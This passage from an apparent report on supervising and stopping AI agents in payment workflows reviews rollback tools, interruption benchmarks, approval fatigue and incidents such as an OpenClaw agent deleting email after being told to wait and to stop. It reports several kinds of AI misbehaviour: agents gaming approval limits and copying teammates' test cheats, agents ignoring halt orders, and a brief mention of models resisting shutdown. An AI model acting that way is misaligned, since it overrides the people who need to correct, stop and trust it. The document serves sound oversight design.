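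They also rated 536 tools that agents can use through MCP. Of the 203 that do more than read, 115 fell into the least reversible class and only 18 into the class for compensation. These ratings are drafts. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving AI suggestions, and only 75 kept their draft rating, while 67 were rated less reversible. The two tools left unrated for lack of evidence were Stripe functions for setting up a payment recipient and converting currency. So a firm can't rely on a published label for the tools that matter most to it.

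Restoring too much can also do harm. In one of Waghmare and Sufi's database tests, deleting a table that the agent had created also erased a row added later. Likewise, if the manufacturer restored its whole accounts ledger to 10:00, it would lose the entries that staff had made since. Adding correcting entries is safer.

Several research systems borrow the saga pattern from databases, which pairs each step of a long transaction with a compensating action that offsets it. *POLAR* (2026) summarises two of these systems. SagaLLM (Chang and Geng, 2025) writes the compensating actions while it builds the workflow and runs them in reverse order after a failure. STRATUS gives an "undo agent" a running list of past actions and reverts a batch of actions if a severity score shows that they made things worse.

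Compensating in reverse order makes sense for payments. Suppose the workflow buys dollars with euros, pays a supplier and marks the invoice as paid. To compensate, the firm reopens the invoice, gets the payment back and then sells the dollars, which it doesn't have until the supplier returns them. If the exchange rate has moved 1% against the firm in the meantime, it loses $2,500 on each $250,000 payment, even if every supplier cooperates.

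A third system, *AgentRewind* (2026), restores the agent's context and working environment together, and keeps a memory of the earlier attempt for the agent to use when it tries again. That could help the agent that matches invoices, because its work consists of files, but it can't undo transactions at a bank.

Such tools are still uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with long-term memory, calls rollback "the rarest capability" and finds that undoing outside effects such as payments is rarer still. The survey also notes that software can undo only what it has recorded. The manufacturer therefore needs to save the gateway's reference number, the invoice and the approver's name when it sends each payment. Without the reference number, staff would have to search bank statements before they could request a recall.

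### Three ways to stop

If the clerk doesn't want to freeze every agent mid-step, a halt at the next safe point lets each agent finish and record its current step but start nothing new. Reduced operation keeps the workflow running under tighter limits, with a person releasing each payment.

| Way of stopping | When it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | Fraud, a stolen credential, or money going to the wrong accounts | Half-finished steps that staff have to check by hand |
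| Halt at the next safe point | An error that will do little harm in the next few minutes, or linked steps that are dangerous to separate | Any mistake in the step that the agents are finishing |
| Reduced operation under human control | Payroll and other payments that can't wait, once staff know which part is faulty | Staff time, and approvals that become careless |

In the example, the three in-flight payments will probably settle whichever option the clerk picks. After an immediate halt, no agent is left to record the result. If the paying agent stops at the next safe point, it sends nothing new, waits until about 10:23 and records three more settled payments. The firm then knows it has paid out $5 million. But if the bank details are wrong because of fraud, those three minutes are better spent asking the bank to block the payments.

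The firm can also use different methods for different agents. It could cut off the paying agent at once, let the invoice agent finish its current file, and have a person release the remaining 20 payments. At three minutes each, that takes an hour. Automation bias is also less of a danger when the person has only 20 payments to check against the original invoices.

The next safe point has to be close enough for a pause to be useful. If the workflow saves a checkpoint only after each batch of ten payments, "finish the current step" could mean sending another $2.25 million. Designers should choose the safe points before the workflow runs and set a time limit for reaching one. If the workflow exceeds that limit, the software should halt it immediately.

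### What the person stopping it must see

A stop button with no information beside it leads the clerk to hesitate, or to stop the run in a way that makes things worse. Before pressing it, the clerk needs to see how much money has settled, how much is in flight, how much is waiting, and when the next payment will leave. The screen should also state what each option would do in this run, for example "Stop now: 3 payments uncertain" rather than "Are you sure?".

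These figures should come from the gateway, because an agent's own report may be out of date or wrong. A list of tasks from the agents can also be incomplete. A2A's function for listing tasks returns only those the caller has permission to see, and at most 50 at a time unless the caller asks for more. A screen that loads only the first page could leave out an agent that is still making payments.

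After the clerk presses stop, the screen has to show whether each stop has only been requested, has been acknowledged by the agent or has been confirmed by the firm. MCP recommends that applications show when someone has requested cancellation, which covers only the first status. For the paying agent, confirmation could mean that the gateway has refused its latest request, or that its process has ended and its credential no longer works. Any stop still unconfirmed after, say, 30 seconds should move to the top of the list with the name of a person who can cut off the agent.

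The clerk then needs the list of uncertain payments, the deadline for recalling each settled one, and the last checkpoint before the error. If several agents are waiting for answers, the screen must show each question beside the payment it concerns. LangGraph matches answers to parallel pauses by ID, so if the screen mixes up the IDs, the clerk's approval of one payment could be applied to another.

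### Correcting one agent may not correct the group

Suppose staff trace the problem to one agent, which had learned that payments above a limit wait for approval and had started splitting invoices to stay below it. Reid and colleagues describe a similar hypothetical case in which agents split purchase orders into pieces of $9,999. Staff correct the invoice-splitting agent and restart the workflow, but the other agents have read the shared log, which lists the split payments as successful.

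In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how this kind of behaviour spreads. The study ran 17 experiments with six commercial models and 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed, or report the fault. In the team experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, usually labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

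Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In live teams, 94% of agents cheated once the record contained a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Vaid then tested whether a correction would help. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater reduced this to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

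A likely reason is that the record shows agents a working method as well as a sign of approval. Rejecting the work removes the approval, but agents can still see the method.

Warnings from honest agents had more effect, but timing mattered. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the record had no labels, compared with 82% when it had already marked the cheat as accepted. In a separate test without labels, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning cut that to 12, and a second cut it to 2. A payment log resembles the accepted case because the gateway has already processed the split payments and reported success.

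Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see six neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But when these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

The experiments were very different from the work of a payments department. Every task was a programming problem, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and about four-fifths of the agents ran on a single OpenAI model. Models also differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Still, the study is good evidence against assuming that fixing the first agent to cheat fixes the whole group.

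In the experiments, when the same agent went on to a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, it cheated again 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the baseline. When restarting the workflow, the manufacturer should therefore replace all the agents that read the log and start the new ones from a checkpoint made before the first split payment. It should also remove the split payments from the notes that agents read, but keep them in the audit trail for people. Vaid has not tested whether removing a bad example stops the spread, so the clerk should release the first payments after the restart by hand and check them for split invoices.

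## Whether agents heed an interruption: an inbox deletion and the InterruptBench experiment

People usually correct or stop a running agent by typing a message. This works only if the software delivers the message in time and the model then changes course. In February 2026, an agent kept deleting a researcher's email while she typed orders to stop, and the software may never have delivered them. InterruptBench, a set of test tasks published the same year, measures how well models adapt after a message arrives.

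### The inbox deletion

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, works on making AI systems do what people intend. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer (hers was a Mac mini) and takes instructions through chat apps. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the workflow had run well for weeks on a test inbox. Yue then gave it access to her real inbox and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to.

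The agent started deleting anyway. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, reproduced Yue's screenshot of the chat. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep. Yue could not stop it from her phone. She ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes there, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Goldman wrote that the agent deleted her entire inbox, but the command in the screenshot spared recent emails and those on the list, so the loss was probably smaller.

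### Why the messages failed

Yue blamed the way OpenClaw handles long conversations. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when a conversation reaches that limit, OpenClaw compresses the older part into a summary. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this compression, and the summary left out her instruction to wait. The test inbox had been too small to trigger it. EU rules require trading firms to test their systems at twice the busiest recent load, and a similar test of OpenClaw might well have revealed the problem.

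Yue had also put her instruction in the wrong place. She typed it into the chat, whereas Tom's Hardware noted that OpenClaw has a memory file whose contents survive compression. Storing the instruction there would have been safer, but the model would still have had to follow it. Yue wanted the agent to wait for her approval, and an instruction in a conversation can't enforce that. If the agent's account had allowed it to read email but not delete it, the agent couldn't have deleted her messages even after losing the instruction.

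The lost instruction explains why the deletions began, but not why they continued after 6:01, since Yue sent her new messages after the compression. OpenClaw treats certain phrases as stop commands. When a user sends one, the software aborts the run regardless of the model's output. Readers told Yue that a plain "stop" was already one of these phrases, but all of her messages had extra words.

Within days, OpenClaw (2026) released a test version that added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the list and accepted exclamation marks. The release notes don't mention Yue, but the new phrases match her messages so closely that coincidence is unlikely. All three of her orders now appear in OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*.

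The documentation of openskynet, a project derived from OpenClaw, says that by default ordinary messages are held until the current run ends and then delivered together. If OpenClaw had the same default in February, Yue's orders waited in a queue while the agent deleted her email. The model would never have received them, so a model better at following instructions would have made no difference.

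The chat window showed Yue's messages as sent, beside the agent's commands, but did not indicate whether the model had received them.

OpenClaw has since changed this. According to OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the software now tries to pass a new message to the agent during the run, and the control screen marks messages that are still waiting. But an ordinary message doesn't interrupt an action already under way. If the agent has launched several actions together, all of them finish first, so ten payments launched as a batch would all go out before the model read "wait". OpenClaw also warns that asking the agent to stop in ordinary words does not confirm that the run has stopped. Stop commands use a separate path that reports the outcome. For background processes, users have to ask the agent to run a kill command, so stopping them again depends on the model.

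Under the new default, one person's message in a shared conversation can also join a run that someone else started, and the run keeps the permissions of whoever started it. A junior clerk who "corrects" the treasurer's payment run could therefore cause a transfer that the clerk has no authority to make. Firms can switch this behavior off, and banks probably should.

Yue saw the damage happening, unlike the founder whose database the Replit agent deleted. A working stop button on her phone would have saved most of her email, but the founder needed a database that blocked deletions during the change freeze. In both cases, the agent's access let it take actions that its instructions prohibited.

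### How InterruptBench works

For *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) built InterruptBench from 165 web tasks that people had already checked for a reliable right answer. The tasks use working copies of a discussion forum, a code-sharing site, an online shop, shop-management software and a map. The agent clicks, types and moves between pages, and its changes persist.

For each task, Claude Opus 4.5 rewrote the original request as a flawed first request plus a later message that repaired it. The researchers reviewed every message by hand. The benchmark covers three kinds of interruption, shown here with invented examples:

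- **Addition** supplies a missing requirement. The user asks for last month's orders, then adds that only unpaid ones count.
- **Revision** corrects a mistake. The user asks for orders from May, then says it should have been March.
- **Retraction** withdraws a requirement. The user asks for unpaid orders over $500, then drops the $500 limit.

The researchers first let the agent carry out the flawed request from start to finish and counted its actions. They then replayed the run, inserted the message after 60% of those actions, and let the agent continue. In a run of 20 actions, the message would arrive after the twelfth. The agent kept its place on the website and everything it had done so far.

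The main measure is SR(k), the share of tasks that the agent completes correctly within k actions after the interruption:

**SR(k) = (1/N) × the number of tasks with τ ≤ k**

N is the number of tasks, and τ is the number of actions a task needed after the message arrived. Suppose an agent is interrupted in five tasks. It finishes four of them after 3, 8, 9 and 24 further actions, and never finishes the fifth. Then SR(5) is 20%, SR(10) is 60% and SR(30) is 80%. SR(k) never falls as k grows, and it levels off at the share of tasks the agent eventually finishes.

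SR(k) doesn't count harm done along the way. An agent that takes eight more actions under the old request and complies on the ninth scores the same as one that spends all nine carrying out the new request. On a map website this hardly matters, but in a payment workflow the first agent might have sent eight wrong payments.

### Results

When users added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50% of the tasks within 10 actions and 55% within 30. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from about 40% to 44%, and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 from 33% to 38%. Agents that adapted usually did so quickly. The three open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, completed between about 22% and 30% of the tasks within 30 actions.

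The table shows final success rates, calculated from the paper's outcome counts. Figures in brackets are for runs that never received the message but had to meet the same final request.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% (13%) | 54% (2%) | 52% (30%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% (13%) | 41% (4%) | 39% (26%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% (8%) | 37% (5%) | 38% (18%) |
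| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% (12%) | 26% (2%) | 30% (16%) |
| Qwen3 | 27% (8%) | 26% (1%) | 28% (20%) |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% (8%) | 18% (2%) | 19% (13%) |

Revisions give the clearest evidence that models use the message. Almost no run succeeded without the correction, so nearly every success came from an agent that had read it and changed course. Retractions are weaker evidence because Opus met the final request in 30% of these tasks without seeing the message, even though the researchers meant every message to be essential.

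Opus's 45% failure rate on additions must include some tasks that it couldn't have done anyway. Zou and colleagues did not include runs in which a model had the complete, correct request from the beginning, so the study can't separate those failures from failures to adapt.

In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether walking or driving to Carnegie Mellon University is quicker, and the agent starts to plan a route from downtown Pittsburgh. The user then adds that the trip starts at Randyland, an art museum in the city. In the failed run, the agent leaves the old starting point in the route form and reports times for the wrong trip. In the successful run, it edits the form and recalculates. Similarly, an agent in a payment workflow might acknowledge a corrected account number but leave the old one in the payment form, so a clerk should check the form as well as the agent's reply.

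### What an interruption costs

The researchers also compared the number of actions and tokens in interrupted runs with those in runs on the same flawed request without the message. Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model produces and providers charge for. With additions, the average number of actions changed by less than one for every model, but token counts varied far more. Haiku produced 44% more tokens, at about 5,600 per task instead of 3,900, while Opus produced 8% more. Much of Haiku's extra text went into tasks that it failed both with and without the message.

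An interruption can also save work. When users withdrew a requirement, Opus needed 12 actions on average instead of 20, and 28% fewer tokens.

Interruptions rarely caused a run to fail when it would otherwise have succeeded. Additions did so in one to five of the 165 tasks, depending on the model, and retractions in five to ten. In Sonnet's four such cases with additions, though, the agent took almost 22 extra actions on average before failing. A needless interruption therefore seems to do little harm on average, which should encourage anyone hesitating to send a correction.

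In another experiment, requests started with several flaws, which users corrected over up to three messages. Opus succeeded in 5% of tasks with no message, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. Each message brought information that the agent needed, so these gains don't show that interrupting more often helps. DeepSeek's rate fell from 21.2% to 20.6% with the third message, a difference of only one task out of 165, though Zou and colleagues treat it as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones.

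Opus reached 42% after three messages and 52% to 55% after one, which may be the more useful comparison. The requests in the three-message test contained more errors, and that alone could explain the gap. Still, a clerk who spots three errors loses little by putting them all in one message, as long as writing it doesn't delay stopping the agent.

Opus did better when the message came 80% of the way through (57%) than when it came at 20% (47%), while Sonnet did slightly worse with the later message. The paper also reports that smaller models perform poorly when messages come late, but its table has identical rows for different models, so that finding needs checking.

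InterruptBench has three limits that matter for a bank. Its messages give the agent information but never tell it to halt, so a high score does not show that an agent would stop. It also has no financial tasks, and the models tested are about a year old.

### Newer models

In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested much newer models on programming tasks in October 2026. They let an agent work for a while, saved its state and ran two copies from that point. One copy continued undisturbed, while the other faced a relevant change: a colleague edited the code, a permission or session expired, or the user corrected or revised the goal. The undisturbed copy shows whether the agent would have succeeded without the change, a comparison that InterruptBench lacks.

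All 17 systems did worse after a change. The success rate of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra fell from 67% to 25%, and that of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 from 62% to 18%. Of the runs in which Astra succeeded undisturbed, only 30% also succeeded after the change, compared with 26% for Fable and 35% for Kimi-K2.6. Kimi is far weaker at programming, with a 20% success rate when undisturbed. Coping with change has evidently not improved as much as programming has. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions, which may do better.

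These scores reflect a strict standard, under which a run failed if it missed any one of several checks, including whether the agent had looked at the current state before editing. In one case the agent's code passed the original tests, but the run failed partly because the agent had not looked again before making its final edits. Most of the changes were also not messages from a person, so the overall figures reflect how agents handle a changing environment more than whether they obey people.

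Every system scored zero on two kinds of change, and both have parallels in payments. In one, the agent's evidence had gone out of date. For example, an agent might check a supplier's bank details at 10:00 and use them to pay at 10:10, even though a clerk corrected the record at 10:05. The payment gateway should therefore repeat the check immediately before each payment.

The other was a change in the agent's tools, permissions or session. A firm might cut off an agent's access and then issue a narrower credential, expecting the agent to carry on within the new limits. On this evidence, it is better to end the run and start a new one.

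Another experiment on five of the systems supports starting afresh. The researchers told the agent that something had changed, showed it the current state and deleted the conversation from before the change. Together these steps raised the share of cases in which both copies succeeded by 6 to 9 percentage points, but only to between 11% and 18%. Deleting the conversation contributed most in four of the five systems.

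Losing part of her agent's conversation caused trouble for Yue because the conversation held the only copy of a rule. A firm that enforces its rules through permissions can clear an agent's history without removing any of those rules.

One case in Huang and colleagues resembles a late stop. A cancellation arrived after the agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, had caused an effect outside its workspace. The agent successfully compensated for that effect, but the run failed a check that it had left other work in the workspace intact. After a late cancellation, staff need to check the agent's clean-up as well as the original mistake.

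### Orders to halt

Unlike a correction, a halt order requires the agent to leave its task unfinished. In Munirathinam's experiments, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini ran about 2.5 more commands on average after the order, which was roughly the rest of the job.

The same study found that agents were more likely to refuse to start work than to stop partway through. When a notice at login prohibited automated access, four commercial models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs. GPT-4o-mini withdrew in all 20 runs, though it never obeyed a halt order once it was working on the server. Gemini 2.5 Flash withdrew at login in only 11 of 20 runs but usually stopped when ordered to midway. A bank therefore can't rely on a test of one behavior to predict the other.

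Munirathinam also tried sending agents a notice to slow down, but it had no measurable effect on how many commands they sent. A firm that wants to keep payroll running at reduced speed should set the limit at the payment gateway.

These were mostly older models. The newest may do better, but SWE-Shift is a reason not to assume so. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that steerability, the capacity to respond to human control during a task, "remains weakly supported" in current coding agents. A bank can test its own agents by ordering them to halt at random points in a simulated run and counting the actions they take afterward.

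Some experiments have also found that models resisted shutdown to finish a task. A stop that depends on the model's cooperation is least reliable in those cases, which is a strong argument for an external stop.

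## How people approve and interrupt: coding-agent data and a mistaken trade at Citigroup

Someone still has to decide to use an external stop. The best evidence on how people make that decision comes from programming, where many people now supervise agents every day. Citigroup's mistaken trade in May 2022 shows how a bank can ask someone for approval twice and still send the wrong order, although no AI agent was involved.

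### What Anthropic measured

Claude Code is a programming agent made by Anthropic. The user types a request, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands until it finishes or asks a question, or until the user interrupts it. Anthropic calls this a turn. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but by January 2026 one turn in a thousand ran for more than 45 minutes.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares users by how many sessions they have completed. At the time, Claude Code asked for permission before each action unless the user changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions.

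These figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them on 18 February 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions in that time averaged about five a day. Such heavy users probably differ from typical newcomers in other ways, so the figures don't show that practice alone changes a person's habits this much.

Claude Code also stops itself to ask questions. On complex tasks, it did so more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. In 35% of these pauses it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval for an action. Anthropic counts such pauses as a form of oversight, though it cautions that they may come at the wrong moments. They also depend on the model detecting its own uncertainty, so an agent that misreads a bakery's sales as €900,000 may not stop to ask.

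The study has little on finance and gives no interruption rates for financial work. It includes a second sample of 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a software tool) by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. Software engineering made up nearly half of these calls, and finance no more than a few percent. One group of calls came from agents trading cryptocurrency for profit. On scales from 1 to 10, Claude rated this group 7.7 for autonomy but only 2.2 for risk. Anthropic could not tell whether the trades were real.

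### Why experienced users interrupt more

Anthropic's explanation is that people supervise differently as they gain experience. Newcomers who check every action in advance have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. On this reading, interrupting more often is a sign of skill. But Anthropic concedes in a footnote that experienced users may also take on harder work and run into more errors.

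Experienced users' turns may also contain more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that a novice's prompt typically led to about 5 actions and an expert's to about 12. If those figures also hold for new and experienced users, interruption rates of 5% and 9% per turn equal 1 and 0.75 interruptions per 100 actions, respectively. Experienced users may therefore not be interrupting more often for the amount of work they supervise. The comparison is rough, because the study rated how well people knew the subject of the task, not how long they had used the product.

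The same study has better evidence that skill matters. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices gave up on 19% of troubled sessions, and everyone else on 5% to 7%. Anthropic compared sessions with similar kinds of work and similar estimated value, so harder tasks can't easily explain the gap. The ratings are somewhat circular, though, because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and judged expertise partly by whether the user corrected the agent.

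Both readings are probably partly right, and the interruption rate can't distinguish between them. Only 32% of interruptions supplied missing context or a correction. Another 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the hardest tasks doubled.

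A bank would therefore learn little from counting interruptions unless it also recorded whether something was wrong each time and how many errors turned up later in runs that nobody interrupted. It should also expect staff to take longer than programmers to judge when an agent needs watching, because a programmer can run the code to see if it works, whereas checking a valuation may take as much expertise as producing it.

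### Approval fatigue

People stop paying close attention to what they approve after many requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue and reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When the agent presented a plan instead of a single command, users rejected 39% of the plans.

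Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In one illustrative sample of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can work freely. An automated reviewer checked the other 720 and approved 713, and an attentive person might have approved nearly all of them too.

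An experiment that Anthropic commissioned is stronger evidence. During a coding session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of 1,053 paid testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue could explain that fall, but not why five in six testers approved the command near the start. The testers were working in a test environment with nothing of their own at risk, so people may be more careful with their own systems.

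Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had pre-approved every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent run almost any program. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the number of individual Codex users who aren't developers has risen 137-fold since August 2025. Many of them may not understand the commands they are asked to approve.

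Anthropic responded to fatigue with auto mode, in which a second model reviews the riskier actions and people see far fewer prompts. In August 2026 it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans, so February's figures for new users describe an older setup. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. Willison accepts that it is better than constant confirmation but points to the 11% it missed and wants more independent testing. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to live systems.

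### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London broker-dealer wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset the risk from a client's order. The order form had separate fields for the basket's value in dollars and the number of units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. At nearly $7,700 a unit, the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

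The FCA investigated the trade, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks' financial soundness. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024) describe five checks that could have caught the mistake.

| Check | What it showed | Why it didn't stop the order |
|---|---|---|
| Value field on the order screen | −58,000,000 | A price feed was down, so the software multiplied the units by −1, and the trader saw the expected digits |
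| Warning pop-up | 711 warnings, with 18 visible at a time | One click overrode all the warnings that traders could override |
| Final confirmation | A total of about $196 billion | The trader clicked "OK" |
| Live monitoring desk | 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds | The staff were covering for an absent team and did not pass the alerts on |
| Second monitoring team | 8 of 234 alerts about suspended orders | A filter removed the rest, and the team sent its email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled |

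The pop-up offered two choices, "Override soft warnings" and "Cancel all". Of the 711 warnings, 65 were hard blocks, which removed $248 billion of the order. The most relevant soft warning, for baskets worth more than $100 million, was at the bottom of the list. Because of the missing prices, it showed only a message that the software could not find the basket's value.

After a few more rejections, a trading algorithm received $189 billion of orders and began selling. Automatic controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders as they traded. The trader had chosen an algorithm that spread the sales over the day, so it sold $1.4 billion, less than 1% of the total, in the nearly 14 minutes before the trader cancelled the rest. One European share index fell just over 4% within five minutes. Citigroup lost $48 million on the trade, and the regulators fined it a total of £61.6 million.

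Knight's staff noticed the problem almost at once and spent most of the time looking for the cause, whereas Citigroup's staff took about 10 of the 14 minutes to notice theirs. Citigroup's monitoring desk saw the market falling, rang other trading desks and checked the news, but did not connect the fall with the bank's own order. At 09:07 the trader looked at a risk screen and saw a large, growing bet against European shares. It took until 09:10:30, and several attempts, to find and cancel the order.

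The trader could cancel the order from the pop-up, but the pop-up did little to distinguish it from an ordinary order. In November 2020 the same desk had taken a small loss that involved another warning in the same pop-up, and the trader involved explained that traders saw the pop-up frequently because of problems with data and price limits. That August, internal auditors had reported that nobody monitored whether traders' overrides were appropriate. Someone used to dismissing the pop-up on good orders will probably dismiss it on a bad one.

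The final confirmation is more troubling because it displayed a figure more than 3,000 times the intended one. Even a clear number may not help if the person expects to click "OK". Someone approving an AI agent's order is in an even weaker position, because they did not choose the figure and may not know what it should be.

A hard block on the basket's total value would have cancelled everything without relying on anyone's attention. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and in 2022 its limit was $4 billion. The London desk adopted the same limit 11 days after the trade.

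### Where to put the gates

Suppose a firm's agents take 1,000 actions a day, 5 of which are harmful. Staff could review all 1,000, or software could select 100 for them to review more closely.

| Arrangement | Harmful actions reviewed | Share that staff recognise | Caught per day, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review all 1,000 | 5 | 60% | 3.0 |
| Review 100; selection finds 4 | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
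| Review 100; selection finds only 3 | 3 | 90% | 2.7 |
| Review 100; attention doesn't improve | 4 | 60% | 2.4 |

Staff can catch more harmful actions if software selects 100 actions for them to review than if they review all 1,000. At a minute per action, this cuts the work from almost 17 hours a day to 1 hour 40 minutes. But the software has to select at least four of the five harmful actions, and staff have to recognise more than 75% of those four. If either condition fails, the firm does better by reviewing everything, provided that staff recognise 60% of the harmful actions when they review all 1,000.

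The experiment with paid testers suggests that 60% is optimistic. At the testers' late-session rate of 5%, reviewers who checked everything would catch one harmful action every four days. At the early rate of 17%, reviewers with the shorter list would catch about two every three days. More than four out of five harmful actions would still go through, so reviewers also need better information about each action on the shorter list.

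One sensible rule is to require approval for actions that are hard to undo. Microsoft's Magentic-UI, an experimental interface for supervising agents that browse the web, always requests approval before actions marked as irreversible and never before harmless ones such as scrolling (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). A language model decides whether the cases in between need approval. In a study with 12 people, half thought it unnecessary to approve adding items to a shopping cart, while several wanted to approve payments.

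A gate can also cover a whole plan. Participants in the same study often edited the agent's plan before it ran, usually to add their own preferences. Claude Code users may reject so many plans partly for the same reason, so a rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous. Microsoft's researchers also replaced the human with a simulated user, a language model that had extra information about each task. The share of tasks completed rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of tasks. Those requests alone can't explain the gain, because the simulated user also commented on plans and supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks.

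In the example, the fifth harmful action is among the 900 that nobody reviews. It goes ahead unless a hard limit blocks it or staff find it while the money is still on hold. The same kind of action may also escape review every day, as split invoices would if the software selected only large payments. Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in OpenAI's system, where a model could do something harmful inside the sandbox without the reviewer seeing it.

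Checking a random sample of unselected actions can reveal harmful ones that the selection rule misses. Suppose the rule misses one harmful action each day, and staff also check 50 of the 900 unselected actions at random, recognising 90% of the harmful ones they check, as before. They have a 5% chance of catching the harmful action each day, but a 64% chance of catching at least one over 20 working days. Once they catch one, the firm can change its selection rule.

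### What to show the person

Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested what helps people find an agent's errors. They ran three studies using Magentic-UI, with 12 participants in each. In one task, the agent calculated how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed answers were wrong. In six runs, the agent couldn't find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Everyone could read the agent's log, but people found it long and repetitive.

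The second study tested shorter summaries. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format was used with different tasks, so the gap may not be reliable. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A loan officer could make the same mistake if an agent followed every normal step but used the wrong sales figure.

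The third study tested an improved interface built around requirements and assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The results are tentative because the study had only 12 participants, but they are a good reason for a bank to measure how many errors reviewers catch before it adopts an interface the reviewers like.

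For the bakery loan, a useful screen would show the €900,000 beside last year's sales and an image of the page the €900,000 came from. It would also list assumptions, such as that the figure covers a full year, and anything the agent looked for but couldn't find. In the Citigroup trade, the software replaced a missing price with −1 and responded to a missing total with a warning that the trader could override. Software should block any order whose value it can't calculate.

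Staff could also enter the total they expect before they see the agents' figure, and the software could block the run if the two are far apart. At Citigroup, the software would have compared $58 million with $444 billion.

The responses a system offers can also affect what people approve. Some of Microsoft's participants wanted an option besides accepting or rejecting an action, and some wanted to return to the faulty step, correct it and continue from there. If rejecting one payment means restarting the whole run, a busy clerk has a reason to approve a doubtful one.

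### When to alert, and how to reward a stop

Alerts should go out while an action can still be stopped with little loss, and they should reach someone who expects them. Citigroup's monitoring desk received 284 separate alerts while covering for another team. A single message with the trader's name and the $189 billion total would have been much harder to overlook.

Two participants in the *Magentic-UI* study wanted the agent to ask several questions in one interruption. Grouping makes sense when the questions concern the same decision, but one click should not dismiss warnings that have different causes. A payment screen could combine 40 alerts about one new bank account into a single question and ask separately about an amount that is far too high.

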